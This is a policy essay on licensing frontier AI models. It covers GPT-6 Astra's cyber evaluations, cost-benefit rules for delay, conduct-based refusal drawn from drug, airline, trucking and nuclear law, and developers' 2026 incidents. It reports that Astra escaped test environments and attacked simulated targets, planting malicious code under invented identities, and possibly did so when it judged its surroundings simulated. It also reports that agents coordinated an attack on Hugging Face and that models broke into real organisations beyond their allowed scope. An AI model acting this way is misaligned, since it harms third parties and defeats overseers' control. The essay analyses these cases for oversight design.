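Outside testers are valuable partly because they think of different tests and have less to gain from a good result, but they depend on the company for access. Apollo had three days with a nearly finished version of Astra, and it could not read Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra with an older model on that point. An authority could require longer access and the right to examine the exact version the company will release. Anderljung and colleagues recommended this kind of outside scrutiny in 2023, and wanted the results to determine whether a model is released freely, with safeguards, or not at all.

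### The file on GPT-6 Astra

No authority had to license Astra, but OpenAI published enough about it to show what an application might look like.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. Critical is the highest cyber level in the Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous models. A model reaches it if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help or, given only a general goal, plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target. OpenAI tightened its controls before it had proof that the model was dangerous, much as a drug regulator would.

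By 1 September it had the proof, because Astra had built an attack on a protected browser that let it run commands on the computer of anyone who opened a certain file. Astra had also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that the model discovered and exploited several unknown flaws that Sol had missed, but left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none of the hardest. An examiner would probably still accept the "critical" rating, since a model can break into many systems without being able to break into all of them.

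When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it let only a small group of testers use the model's most advanced cyber abilities, and it planned to extend access to more people doing defensive work. The model refused a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considered risky. A new system monitored the model's reasoning and actions and could stop a task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

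The most worrying evidence came from AISI, which gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra went outside the exercise and attacked targets on the simulated internet. It wrote malicious code for other people's open-source projects, sometimes inventing identities and making useful contributions first to win the developers' trust. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, this happened in only 2 of 500 runs. In its own account, published on 28 September, AISI reported that Astra made such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

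OpenAI's main argument was that Astra was better aligned than Sol, meaning more likely to do what people intend and stay within its limits. OpenAI's own tests support this. In one, OpenAI hid an easier but forbidden target near a very difficult hacking task. Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55% of runs and Astra never did. But AISI found the opposite ranking in a different situation, which suggests that neither result is a good guide to behaviour in general. An authority also has to decide whether a model is safe enough, and a comparison with its predecessor doesn't show that. If Astra misbehaves half as often as Sol but can do three times as much damage when it does, the expected harm is higher.

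AISI's result also has an important weakness. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it knows that nothing is real, the result is much less alarming. AISI was still investigating this when Astra went on sale. But the OpenAI report adds that, in real incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before taking forbidden actions. A model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation could still break into a real computer.

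If an authority had to show that Astra was unsafe in the form OpenAI meant to sell, it probably could not have refused permission, because the attacks in AISI's experiment took place only in a simulation. If OpenAI had to show that the model was safe, the authority would have had good reason to ask for more time. It could have had AISI run the experiment on the exact version customers would get, with the same safeguards, and waited for the work on whether Astra attacked only when it suspected a simulation. Neither step would have required years of research.

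In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of the next model in the series, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI had released the first Astra despite rating its abilities as critical, so ability alone evidently did not stop the second. The decision seems to have depended on whether the company could trust the model to respect its limits. That is a sensible reason for a company to withhold a product, and a law could adopt it. But in both cases OpenAI set the standard, ran most of the tests and judged the results. A company in more financial trouble, or with a rival about to release something similar, might have judged them differently.

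### When a delay is worth its cost

Suppose the authority has read the file and is considering a delay. Let *p* be the chance of a disaster that the delay would remove, *H* the loss if the disaster happened, *B* the benefit that the public gets from the model each month, and *T* the length of the delay in months. Some of the risk may remain whatever the authority does, because other developers will supply a similar model. Let *c* be that share. The delay then prevents an expected loss of (1 − *c*)*pH* and costs *BT*, so the authority should delay if

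(1 − *c*)*pH* > *BT*.

In an invented example, a disaster would cost $100 billion, and a three-month delay would remove a 1% chance of it. The model is worth $200 million a month to the public, so the delay costs $600 million. If others would create 20% of the risk anyway (*c* = 0.2), the delay prevents an expected loss of $800 million, and the authority should delay. If others would create 50%, it prevents only $500 million, and the authority should approve. The decision changes at *c* = 0.4. How soon others match a refused model is therefore one of the most important facts in the decision, and a later section reviews the evidence on it.

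Here, *p* is only the part of the risk that the delay removes, which may be much less than the whole risk. It could be large if the company would spend the three months fixing a known fault, but it is close to zero if everyone would simply wait and the company would then release the same model. An authority should therefore be able to name what it expects the company or the testers to do during the delay.

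*B* includes the benefit of defenders using the model to find and repair flaws, and should not be confused with the company's revenue. For a model like Astra, those repairs could be a large part of *B*. *H* is hard to express in money if the disaster would kill people. Someone who thinks an irreversible catastrophe deserves extra weight can use a higher *H*, but should do so openly.

The greatest difficulty is that nobody knows *p* accurately enough. With the other numbers unchanged and *c* at 0.2, the authority should delay if *p* is above 0.75% and approve if it is below. None of the tests in Astra's file was precise enough to distinguish 0.5% from 1%. Suppose the experts' estimates range from 0.2% to 3%. Delay would then prevent an expected loss of between $160 million and $2.4 billion, and its cost of $600 million falls well inside that range. The decision therefore depends on who has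 the burden of proof. The authority works from the high estimates if the applicant has to prove safety, until the applicant gives it a reason not to, and from the low estimates if the government has to prove danger.

The authority may also have a better choice than delay or full approval. Suppose it could allow the release but limit the most dangerous functions to vetted users for three months. If this removed 80% of the risk that the delay would remove and gave up 20% of the benefit, it would cost $120 million and prevent an expected loss of $640 million or $400 million, depending on *c*. The table compares the delay and the restriction with an unrestricted release.

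| Choice for three months (invented numbers) | Net gain if *c* = 0.2 | Net gain if *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the release | $200 million | −$100 million |
| Release with restrictions | $520 million | $280 million |

Restriction is the best choice in both cases, which may explain why OpenAI chose it for Astra. This result depends on how well the restrictions work. If they removed only 10% of the risk, they would prevent $80 million in harm at *c* = 0.2, which is less than they cost, and delay would again be the best choice.

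### Wrongly approving and wrongly refusing

An authority can err by approving a model that causes a disaster or by refusing one that would have done much more good than harm. The formula gives equal weight to a dollar lost through either mistake, but officials may not.

The history of drug regulation suggests that officials who want to avoid blame have a reason to refuse too much. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, rejected the application for thalidomide, which turned out to cause birth defects. *Certified Safe* reports that most of the harm occurred abroad, though there were 17 cases in the United States. Congress responded by strengthening the FDA, as it had after the poisonings of 1937. Victims of a bad approval can be identified, and they or their families can testify before Congress, but someone who dies because a good drug arrived two years late usually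 doesn't know that the delay was responsible.

The effect on decisions could be large. In the example above, the authority should approve at *c* = 0.5, because a delay would prevent $500 million of harm and cost $600 million. If an official counts harm from an approval at three times its real size, the $500 million becomes $1.5 billion and the official delays. The delay leaves the public $100 million worse off on average, with no identifiable victims.

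Drug law corrects for this to some extent. For drugs that treat life-threatening or severely debilitating illnesses, federal regulations require the FDA to apply the grounds for refusal concerning safety, missing information and effectiveness according to separate considerations. The U.S. Code also requires a structured assessment of benefits and risks, although Congress specified that this does not change the criteria for approval. The law could similarly require an AI authority to publish its estimate of the harm a refusal would cause, including attacks that defenders might have prevented with the model.

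But AI officials might not lean towards refusal. The applicants would be among the richest companies in the world, and they would complain about delays. President Trump has opposed measures that might slow the industry, so an official who blocked a popular model could lose their job before anyone learned whether the model was dangerous. Until a frontier model causes a disaster as visible as the poisonings of 1937, political pressure may well push officials to approve too much.

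## Refusing because of the applicant's past conduct

Most of the evidence in an application comes from the applicant, as it would have for GPT-6 Astra, so an authority has to judge the applicant's honesty as well as the model's behaviour. Many licensing laws therefore include conduct grounds for refusal, which concern the applicant's record rather than the product.

### Why the record matters

A company's record helps to predict what it will do with a licence. Officials can inspect a bus on the day its owner applies, but the owner will then run it for years, mostly unsupervised. An owner who skipped brake repairs at a previous company may well skip them again, because they have the same habits and perhaps the same money troubles.

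An applicant's poor record can justify delaying a model that the authority would otherwise approve. In the earlier example of a three-month delay, with *c* at 0.2, the authority should delay a model if the delay would remove more than a 0.75% chance of disaster. Suppose the test results would suggest a 0.5% chance for an average company, which is low enough to approve. If companies with this applicant's record fail three times as often as average, a better estimate is 1.5%. The authority should then delay the model, provided the company would use the time to correct whatever caused its earlier failures.

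Officials also depend on what the applicant tells them. Suppose one model in ten is unsafe, and a safety test gives the right answer 95% of the time. If an honest company reports that its model passed, the chance that the model is unsafe falls to about 0.6%. If a dishonest company reports half of its failures as passes, the chance is about 5.6%, almost ten times as high, even though the two applications would look identical.

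A regulator may refuse a company because its record suggests it will cause harm or because it can't be trusted to report honestly, and these reasons can apply to different companies. A company that has many accidents and reports them all is likely to have more, but the regulator can rely on its reports. Another company may have altered its test data even though it has never hurt anyone. Neither reason is about punishment, which is a matter for the courts. Both reasons disappear if a company has really changed, so a fair rule needs to give it some way to show that.

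### How laws word the test

Anyone who wants to make or distribute controlled drugs in the United States must register with the Attorney General, who can refuse. Under the U.S. Code, he must consider a maker's or distributor's convictions under drug laws, "past experience" in the business and "such other factors" as may be relevant to public health and safety. For doctors and pharmacies, the list ends with "such other conduct which may threaten the public health and safety." The burden differs between makers and distributors. The Attorney General registers a maker of the most tightly controlled drugs *if* he finds this consistent with the public interest, but registers a distributor *unless* he finds it inconsistent, so in a doubtful case he would refuse the maker but register the distributor.

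The rule for airlines is much more specific. Under eCFR's *Issuing or denying a certificate*, the Federal Aviation Administration may refuse an applicant if it previously revoked that applicant's certificate. It may also refuse if a key manager, a controller or a substantial owner held a similar position at another airline that lost its certificate, or is losing it, and that person "materially contributed" to the cause. These grounds don't cover an airline that has paid dozens of fines but never lost its certificate, though officials could still conclude that it can't operate safely.

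British gun law relies on a broad judgment about a person. The *Firearms Act 1968* makes it an offence to possess most firearms without a certificate, and section 27 requires the applicant to be fit to be "entrusted with a firearm," in the words of the official *Guide on Firearms Licensing Law* (2013). The test for shotguns, which doesn't use the word "fit," is whether the person can have one without danger to public safety or the peace, although many of the same factors are relevant under the guide. The *Firearms Act 1937* went further and excluded anyone "for any reason unfitted" to have a gun. Such broad wording lets police consider behaviour that legislators didn't think to list, but it makes it hard for applicants to predict what will count against them.

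The closest model for frontier AI is probably the FDA's Application Integrity Policy, because drug companies, like AI developers, supply most of the data about their own products. The FDA adopted the policy in response to a scandal over generic drugs. According to the agency's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991), investigators found that four FDA employees had taken illegal payments from generic drug companies and eleven companies had falsified data in their applications.

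Under the policy, the FDA generally stops the scientific review of a company's applications when a pattern of misconduct raises a significant question about the data. Its staff first find out whether the data are reliable, so they don't have to spend months studying figures that may be fraudulent. If an application contains fraudulent data, the FDA ordinarily refuses it, even if the company offers to replace the data. The company has to submit a new application that identifies what was false in the old one, and its chief executive or another top official has to certify that the new one is true.

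### Which acts count, and whose

Past conduct should count if it is evidence about future safety or the applicant's honesty. The drug statute accordingly counts convictions for drug offences, not convictions in general. Bribery can also be relevant, although paying an official doesn't alter a laboratory result. In every case where a company had paid FDA employees, the FDA later found fraudulent submissions from the same company. In most cases where it found fraud or discrepancies in one application, it later found more in others. These findings are a good reason to look beyond the application that first caused suspicion. They are less useful for estimating how much a bribe raises the chance of fraud, because investigators presumably searched these companies much harder than companies that had paid nobody.

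Drug companies objected that they might make a false statement by accident. The FDA answered that carelessness can also make data unreliable, which is right if the purpose is to protect the review rather than punish the company. The staff instructions in the FDA's *Application Integrity Policy* cover errors caused by incompetence or negligence, and define a "pattern" as more than one instance. Two mistakes could therefore be enough, but they must concern something important to the evaluation. If only one application is affected, FDA staff normally deal with the problem in the ordinary review, unless it comes from a wider failing such as untrained or untrustworthy employees.

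The airline rule sets no limit on how far back officials may look. They could refuse a new airline a certificate because one of its managers helped to ruin another airline 25 years ago, although they may choose to overlook it. For prediction, it makes more sense to give incidents less weight as they age. SafeStat, a system that federal trucking officials used to choose companies for review, counted recent crashes twice as heavily as older ones, according to a 2007 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. An AI authority could halve an incident's weight every three years, so that it counted for a quarter after six. But this would reward a company that hid an incident for six years, so the weight of a concealed act should start to fall only when officials find out about it.

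Regulators have to decide whose acts count as the company's. The FDA treats anything an employee or agent does as the applicant's own act. If an outside laboratory supplied false data, the FDA considers whether the company knew or should have known, and whether the same laboratory supplied data for other applications. This gives companies a strong reason to supervise their staff and contractors. But the people responsible can leave and behave the same way at another company. The airline rule addresses this by counting people's past conduct against their next employer, but only if they are senior and contributed to the earlier failure, so a pilot who worked for a bad airline can fly for a new one without endangering its certificate.

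An AI law would probably need to consider the past conduct of both companies and individuals. If a laboratory's head of safety testing falsified results and then moved to a competitor, an authority that looked only at companies would continue to distrust the old laboratory and see nothing wrong with the new one.

### Suspicion and proof

A licensing authority usually doesn't have to wait for a criminal conviction before acting on an applicant's past conduct. Under the U.S. Code, proceedings to deny a drug registration are independent of any prosecution. The FDA can stop reviewing an application without a conviction or a hearing if it has a reasonable basis for doubting the data.

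Drug companies wanted a chance to respond before the FDA paused a review. The FDA said it would usually notify them, but it saw no need for a hearing, because a pause is neither a punishment nor a final decision. One critic replied that a company whose applications nobody reads is in effect banned, and that Congress had given the FDA no power to ban anyone. The FDA answered that a pause affects the timing of approval but doesn't prevent it. That is true, but a pause can still amount to a ban, especially for products that go out of date as quickly as frontier models.

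The proof an authority needs should depend on what it intends to do. Let *q* be the chance that a company has falsified its data. Stopping the application costs *D* if the company is honest, and continuing costs *L* if it isn't. The authority should stop if *qL* is greater than (1 − *q*)*D*, which means that

*q* > *D* / (*D* + *L*).

Suppose, using invented figures, that relying on false data would cause an expected loss of $450 million, and that a short pause to investigate would cost an honest company and its customers $50 million. A 10% chance of fraud is then enough to justify the pause. If a permanent ban would cost $900 million when the company was honest, the authority should be at least 67% sure of fraud before imposing it. The same evidence can therefore justify an investigation but not a ban.

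The FDA also allows exceptions for products that patients badly need. Its staff can continue to review an important new treatment, such as a drug for AIDS, while other staff check the company's data. An AI authority might do the same for a model that hospitals or network defenders urgently needed, though it should probably rely on outside tests until it had settled its doubts about the developer's results.

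### Old owners behind a new name

A conduct rule is easy to evade if the applicant can reapply as a different company. In August 2008 a bus crashed in Sherman, Texas, killing 17 passengers. GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012) reports that the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) had ordered the bus company to stop operating two months earlier, but it had continued under a new identity, as what officials call a chameleon carrier.

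Before the crash, a banned company could easily evade its ban by applying again online with the same name, address and telephone number, because nobody compared new applications with old records. In 2009 GAO identified 20 bus companies that were probably banned operators under new names. One was in a church, next door to the church-run school that had housed the old company. Another was in a shop with the old company's brochures and business cards on the counter.

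FMCSA began checking new bus companies soon after the crash and added removal firms in 2009. Its software looked for matches with companies that had bad records, and staff then compared the application with websites and state filings and asked the applicant to explain. But in 2010 these two groups made up only 2% of new applicants. The other 98%, mostly freight companies, faced only a brief set of questions at an audit up to 18 months after they had started work. Officials also had no power to reject a business that carried only its own goods. Such a business could start driving as soon as it received a registration number. GAO reports that FMCSA extended its checks to all new carriers in February 2016.

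A match does not prove that two companies are connected. They may have chosen the same name, or one may have bought the other's old trucks. Owners also have legitimate reasons to form a new company, such as a death or a divorce. FMCSA therefore had to show that a suspected company was the legal successor of the banned one. After a confusing decision in 2010, its staff were unsure whether state or federal law set the standard, so they collected evidence for both, which took longer.

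The penalty was also small, at $200 to $500 for a company's first evasion of the rules. The old company behind the brochures on the shop counter owed about $5,000 for 11 safety violations, so changing its name would have saved it money even if it was certain to be caught. FMCSA could add the old company's unpaid fines to the new company's bill, but only if it proved the two were connected.

An AI developer couldn't easily disappear, because officials would notice where its computers and researchers went. But a large company could put a new model into a subsidiary with no history. A licensing law should therefore require applicants to name their controllers, senior staff and any earlier developer whose weights they use, and should make a false answer a ground for refusal in itself.

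### Winning back trust

The FDA sets unusually detailed conditions for a company to regain its trust. The company must cooperate with investigators and take authority over regulated work away from everyone who was or may have been involved in the misconduct, though it needn't dismiss them. It must search all its applications for other wrongdoing with the help of an outside consultant, who sends any reports to the FDA and the company at the same time. The head of the company must sign a plan to prevent the misconduct from happening again. FDA inspectors then visit to check that the company has done all this.

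Simultaneous reporting is useful because the company can't edit bad news before the regulator sees it. An AI authority could impose the same condition on outside testers. The FDA doesn't rely on the consultant alone. When a critic pointed out that a consultant in an earlier case had missed false statements, the FDA replied that it would also do its own checks.

Satisfying these conditions can take a long time. The FDA's *Application Integrity Policy List* names companies whose applications it has stopped reviewing or whose approvals it is withdrawing. Diagnostic Products Corporation left the list after 18 months, but Hill Dermaceuticals stayed on it from 2011 to 2021. The FDA added the Indian company Ranbaxy in February 2009 for its plant at Paonta Sahib, and Ranbaxy was still listed in August 2026. The list then had eleven companies, and the FDA believed five of them were out of business.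 The policy may have driven some of those five out of business, or they may have been failing already.

The FDA's policy does little to encourage companies to report their own fraud. One company told the FDA that an applicant that discovers fraud in its own files has no reason to report it if it thinks the FDA is unlikely to find it. The FDA agreed that incentives were important but left them out of the policy. It also refused to make a general exception for companies that cooperate, although it said that cooperation would probably help them re-establish their credibility.

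A rule that counts every past incident equally, however officials learned of it, gives a company a reason to stay silent. This could be a serious weakness in an AI law, since an authority would often learn of an incident inside a laboratory only if the laboratory reported it. Suppose disclosure costs a company *F*, concealment costs it *G* if discovered, and the chance of discovery is *d*. A company that cares only about money will disclose if *F* is less than *dG*. With a 10% chance of discovery, concealment that is discovered has to cost more than ten times as much as disclosure for the company to report the incident.

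### A nuclear plant refused and then licensed

In January 1984 a licensing board of the NRC refused Commonwealth Edison permission to operate its nearly finished Byron nuclear plant in Illinois because the company had not properly supervised its contractors. In *Review of ALAB-793*, Fitzgerald (1985) sent the NRC's commissioners the appeal decision, which explains how the poor supervision led to a refusal and how the company got the refusal reversed.

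A company building a nuclear plant must check that the safety-related parts are built correctly. It may leave the checking to its contractors but remains responsible for it. In early 1982 an NRC team found no serious defects at the Byron plant but did find weaknesses in how contractors had chosen and certified their inspectors. If those inspectors were incompetent, they might have missed defects anywhere in the plant, and the NRC couldn't reasonably check everything itself.

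Commonwealth Edison therefore had qualified people repeat a sample of the inspections, starting with each selected inspector's first 90 days of work. An inspector passed if the reinspectors agreed with at least 95% of the inspector's original judgments on objective matters, such as dimensions, and 90% of those on the appearance of welds. If an inspector failed, the reinspectors checked the next 90 days of work. After a second failure, they checked the rest of that inspector's work and added more inspectors to the sample.

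The board refused the licence before it had the final results. According to the *Proposed Supplemental Initial Decision*, a draft by the plant's opponents, the board had ruled for the company on seven of the eight disputed issues, but the company had not met its burden of proof on quality. A 1982 NRC ruling records the opponents' broader argument that violations at Commonwealth Edison's other nuclear plants showed the company was unable or unwilling to follow the rules. The board stressed that it had not found the company "institutionally unable or unwilling" to run a reliable quality programme. Its doubts were about the inspectors at two contractors, one for electrical work and one for piping.

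In May an appeal board agreed that the plant couldn't have a licence while those doubts remained, but it said the licensing board should have waited for the results, and sent the case back. All the sampled inspectors from the two contractors and a testing laboratory then passed on objective matters. Five failed on welds at first, one of them twice, and the company extended the sample. Engineers concluded that none of the defects they assessed affected safety, but they were not neutral, because they worked for the firm that had designed the plant. The licensing board authorised the licences in October, nine months after refusing them, and the appeal board upheld that decision in December.

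At Byron, the company's past conduct was evidence about a plant that nobody could inspect completely. The refusal also made clear what the company had to show, that its inspectors had been competent. If an AI authority found that a developer's testers had been careless, it could similarly have outsiders repeat a random sample of the tests, and enlarge the sample if the results didn't match. But this would work only if the developer had kept full records of the original tests and the exact version of the model, because a model in constant development, unlike a power plant, changes during the dispute.

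### How well a record predicts accidents

Trucking offers rare evidence on whether companies with a suspicious past do more harm. GAO compared the records of new carriers from 2005 to 2010 with those of every company registered since 1974. It classed an applicant as suspect if its details closely matched those of an earlier company with a motive to hide, such as a severe crash, a fine, an order to stop operating or a bankruptcy. GAO found that 18% of suspect applicants were involved in severe crashes, compared with 6% of other new applicants. Crashes involving the suspect applicants killed 217 people and injured 3,561, according to Truckinginfo's *FMCSA Urged to Step Up Effort Against Reincarnated Carriers*.

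The table combines those percentages with GAO's yearly counts of applicants.

| New carriers, 2005–2010 | Suspects | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 5,640 | About 320,600 |
| Share involved in a severe crash | 18% | 6% |
| Number involved in a severe crash | About 1,000 | About 19,200 |
| Number not involved in one | About 4,600 | About 301,400 |

A threefold difference in risk is large, and a regulator that ignored it would waste useful information. But if officials had refused every suspect, about 4,600 of the 5,640 would have lost their businesses even though they had no severe crash. About 95% of the companies that had a severe crash would still have received permission, because they weren't suspects.

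The benefit would also have been smaller than it appears in the table, because other companies would have carried the freight. If ordinary newcomers had replaced the suspects, about 340 companies would have had severe crashes instead of 1,000. Officials would have had to refuse about eight suspects to reduce the number of companies with severe crashes by one.

The threefold figure is uncertain. GAO did not exclude applicants that never operated and so could not have crashed, and FMCSA reported that thousands leave the industry shortly after applying. If companies that never operated were more common among real newcomers than among old businesses that already had trucks and customers, the comparison exaggerates the difference in crash risk between companies that did operate. But some suspects must have matched a bad company by coincidence, which makes the real chameleons look safer than they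 were. If half the suspects were innocent and had the ordinary 6% risk, the other half had a risk of 30%.

GAO's test also involved more than a bad record, because its suspects appeared to have both a troubled past and a new identity. People who hide their past may be worse than those who apply under their own names, so GAO's 2007 report is a better guide to the record alone. It found that SafeStat, which relied largely on companies' past records, was about 83% better than random selection at identifying carriers that would go on to have many crashes. A standard statistical model did about 9% better than SafeStat, whose designers had chosen the weights by expert judgment. An AI authority would have little hope of building such a model, because it would have only a few applicants and, so far, no catastrophe to learn from. It would have to depend on expert judgment and should be modest about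 how accurate that judgment is.

For rarer disasters, the proportion of harmless applicants among those refused would be far higher. Suppose a bad record raises the risk of a catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.3%. Of every 1,000 applicants refused on this basis, 997 would have caused no catastrophe. But if the catastrophe would cost $100 billion and a company with an ordinary record would take the applicant's place, each refusal prevents an expected loss of $200 million. Refusal is worthwhile if it costs less than that and nothing cheaper would reduce the risk as much.

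Inspecting a suspect applicant more closely often costs less than refusing it. GAO wanted FMCSA officials to use the matches to choose which companies to investigate, rather than to refuse every suspect, because tens of thousands of companies applied each year and officials couldn't investigate them all. An AI authority would have few enough applicants to investigate every one, and could use each applicant's record to decide how many of the applicant's tests to repeat.

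## How the records of AI companies would be judged

California has already suspended the permits of an AI company, Cruise, partly because of how it dealt with officials. Cruise was a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, and the state's permit rules for such cars included grounds based on the product and grounds based on the company's conduct.

### Cruise's accident and its report

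On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and dragged her 20 feet, according to Claims Journal (2024). Three weeks later the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, with immediate effect and no end date.

The *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites four provisions. Two supplied a product ground, that the cars' performance showed they were not safe for the public, and a conduct ground, that Cruise had misrepresented information about the safety of its technology. The other two were a broad rule covering anything a company, its staff or its contractors do that makes testing an unreasonable risk, and the DMV's duty to act at once when road safety requires it.

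Cruise kept its permit to test cars with a safety driver. This exception makes more sense as a response to the product ground, because a safety driver can stop a car from dragging someone but doesn't make the company's reports more accurate.

The DMV believed Cruise had failed to disclose full details of the collision, KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* reported. Cruise replied that it had shared the video proactively and swiftly, according to *Cruise Shuts Down Self Driving Cars Due to California Safety Concerns*. The company had five days to appeal, and it stopped its driverless taxis across the country.

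In November 2024 Cruise admitted that it had given the federal road-safety regulator a false record to influence the investigation of the crash. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, announced a $500,000 payment and a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors drop a charge if the company keeps its promises. The admission makes the DMV's accusation much easier to believe, though it doesn't prove it, because it concerned a different regulator. If the DMV had waited for the admission, Cruise could have kept its permits for another year.

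Another driver had caused the first impact, and an honest report might have led mainly to questions about the car's software, which engineers can fix. Once officials doubted the report, they also had reason to doubt anything Cruise told them about the repair.

### Good repute in British law

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a company or person must take responsibility for how each authorised self-driving vehicle drives. Ministers must design the rules so that, as far as reasonably practicable, whoever takes this role is "of good repute", financially sound and competent. The Act sets the same aims for licensed operators who oversee journeys with nobody in charge inside the vehicle.

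British bus and lorry licensing has long used a test of good repute. Someone with an unspent conviction (one the law doesn't yet treat as too old to count) for a serious or relevant offence clearly fails it. Beyond that, what good repute means for self-driving cars is still undecided. In *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a call for evidence from December 2025, the UK government suggests considering convictions of the applicant and its senior people, character references, and disciplinary action by professional or regulatory bodies. It also asks the public what else should count.

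A test limited to convictions could miss Cruise's false report, because a deferred prosecution is not a conviction. A test that included regulators' decisions would probably catch Cruise because of the suspension, but it would miss a company that had misled a regulator and escaped discipline. References would add little, since a large company can easily find favorable ones. A better test would count any false statement to a safety regulator, if there is good evidence of it, regardless of the punishment.

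No company has yet faced the British test. The UK government's *Automated passenger service permits* gives a target of the second half of 2027 for the full authorisation scheme. Before then, Parliament has to approve a statement of what counts as safe driving. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* expected the remaining consultation on the wider rules to come around the turn of the year.

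According to *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026), a temporary permit scheme for driverless passenger services opened on 15 May 2026, but no operator in London had completed even the first stage by early September. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers there on 3 September under ordinary minicab licensing, so every car has a licensed human driver who is legally responsible for the journey. Officials can therefore rely on a familiar test of the driver while they decide how to judge the company.

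### The character clause in New York's AI bill

New York legislators have considered a conduct test for AI companies in general. The *advanced artificial intelligence licensing act*, which Assembly member Vanel introduced in October 2023, would have required a licence to operate any "high-risk" AI system in the state. High-risk systems included those that drive vehicles, influence medical treatment or build psychological profiles for advertising, so the bill would have covered far more than frontier models.

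The bill would have let New York's secretary of state refuse a licence on finding that the "ethics, experience, character and general fitness" of the applicant, or of anyone associated with it, did not "command the confidence of the community" or support a belief that the applicant would run the business honestly, fairly and efficiently. The clause gives no other reason for refusal. The bill dealt with dangerous products separately, by prohibiting certain kinds of system.

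A company's honesty is worth asking about, but the community's confidence in it is a poor test of safety. A company can lose that confidence because its chief executive is unpopular or its product puts people out of work. A government may also fall out with a developer for reasons unrelated to accidents, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests, and an official could use such a vague clause to punish the developer.

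"Anyone associated with the applicant" is broad too, and could include an investor with no control over safety. Another clause would have let the secretary bar people who helped develop an unregistered high-risk system from future licences. That could include a junior engineer who might not have known that the employer had failed to register. American airline rules are fairer on this point, because they count only senior people who materially contributed to an earlier failure.

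The bill's reporting rules are more useful. A licensee would have had to notify the state of any malfunction that harmed someone or lasted long enough to do so, and to review the past year's incidents in an annual report. It could have lost its licence for failing to report. But the bill set no deadline for notifying the state, and the penalty for a knowingly false statement was a fine of at most $500, up to six months in prison, or both. The prison term might worry an executive, but the fine is too small to matter to an AI company.

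These rules probably also would not have covered a model that broke into someone's computers during testing. Except for autonomous weapons, the bill required a licence only once a system was performing its intended function.

*Assembly Bill A8195* never left committee, and legislators reintroduced it in the next session as the *advanced artificial intelligence licensing act* (New York State Senate).

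### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, several frontier developers' AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, got into other people's computers. A licensing authority would have to judge these incidents as part of each developer's record. Under an ordinary conduct test, it would ask whether the company had been careless, how soon it told the people affected, and what it changed afterwards.

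| Incident | When it happened | How it came out | Delay | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July; OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July | 3 days to the victim's disclosure, 7 days to OpenAI's finding | Paused some training for two weeks |
| OpenAI agents accessed an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | The Australian government learned of it on 10 September | 84 days | Paused training of its most capable models in late September, after a further incident |
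| Anthropic models broke into three organisations during wrongly configured tests | From April | Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | Stopped external cyber tests and paused riskier training for several weeks |

Meta made its own disclosure on 5 August. In September, Google confirmed breaches that had happened in May.

The Hugging Face attack seems to reflect worst on OpenAI's supervision. METR, a research group that tests AI models, investigated the attack and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had exchanged messages, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents only after the victim had announced it. An authority could fairly conclude that OpenAI had not watched its own test closely enough, which is a serious failing but not dishonesty.

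The 84-day delay in the Medicare case is harder to interpret. If OpenAI knew in June what its agents had done, it waited almost three months to tell a foreign government, and an authority should trust its other reports less. If it found the access in September while searching old records, it reported quickly once it knew, and the delay is evidence of poor monitoring. A company could always claim to have found out the day before it reported, so a licensing law should make companies record when they first had reason to suspect an incident and let officials inspect the logs.

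A similar question is when Anthropic noticed its breaches, which began in April and affected three organisations. If the company had noticed the first one at the time, it might have prevented the others. If it noticed and carried on testing in the same way, its conduct was much worse than if it discovered all three together in July.

### Whether an accident in testing is misconduct

A developer that asks an agent to practise hacking has chosen a dangerous activity. It designs the test environment and decides whether the agent can reach the internet, while organisations outside the test have not agreed to take part. Lack of intent does not by itself excuse the developer, since the FDA treats even careless false statements as a reason to doubt a drug company's data. A developer that can't contain a model in its own tests may struggle to control it once thousands of customers are using it.

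On the other hand, developers run these tests to find out how dangerous a model is. If every escape counted as misconduct, the easiest way to keep a clean record would be to test less or set only easy tasks. Much of the evidence about GPT-6 Astra came from difficult hacking exercises. A rival that never ran them would have had no such accidents to report, but that would not have made its model any safer.

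A good compromise is to judge a company by what a competent developer should have known at the time. A first escape that few people had expected is better evidence about the model and the test than about the company's character. By late July, however, every frontier developer knew that agents could leave a test and attack a real company, so failing to check for that afterwards would be much harder to excuse.

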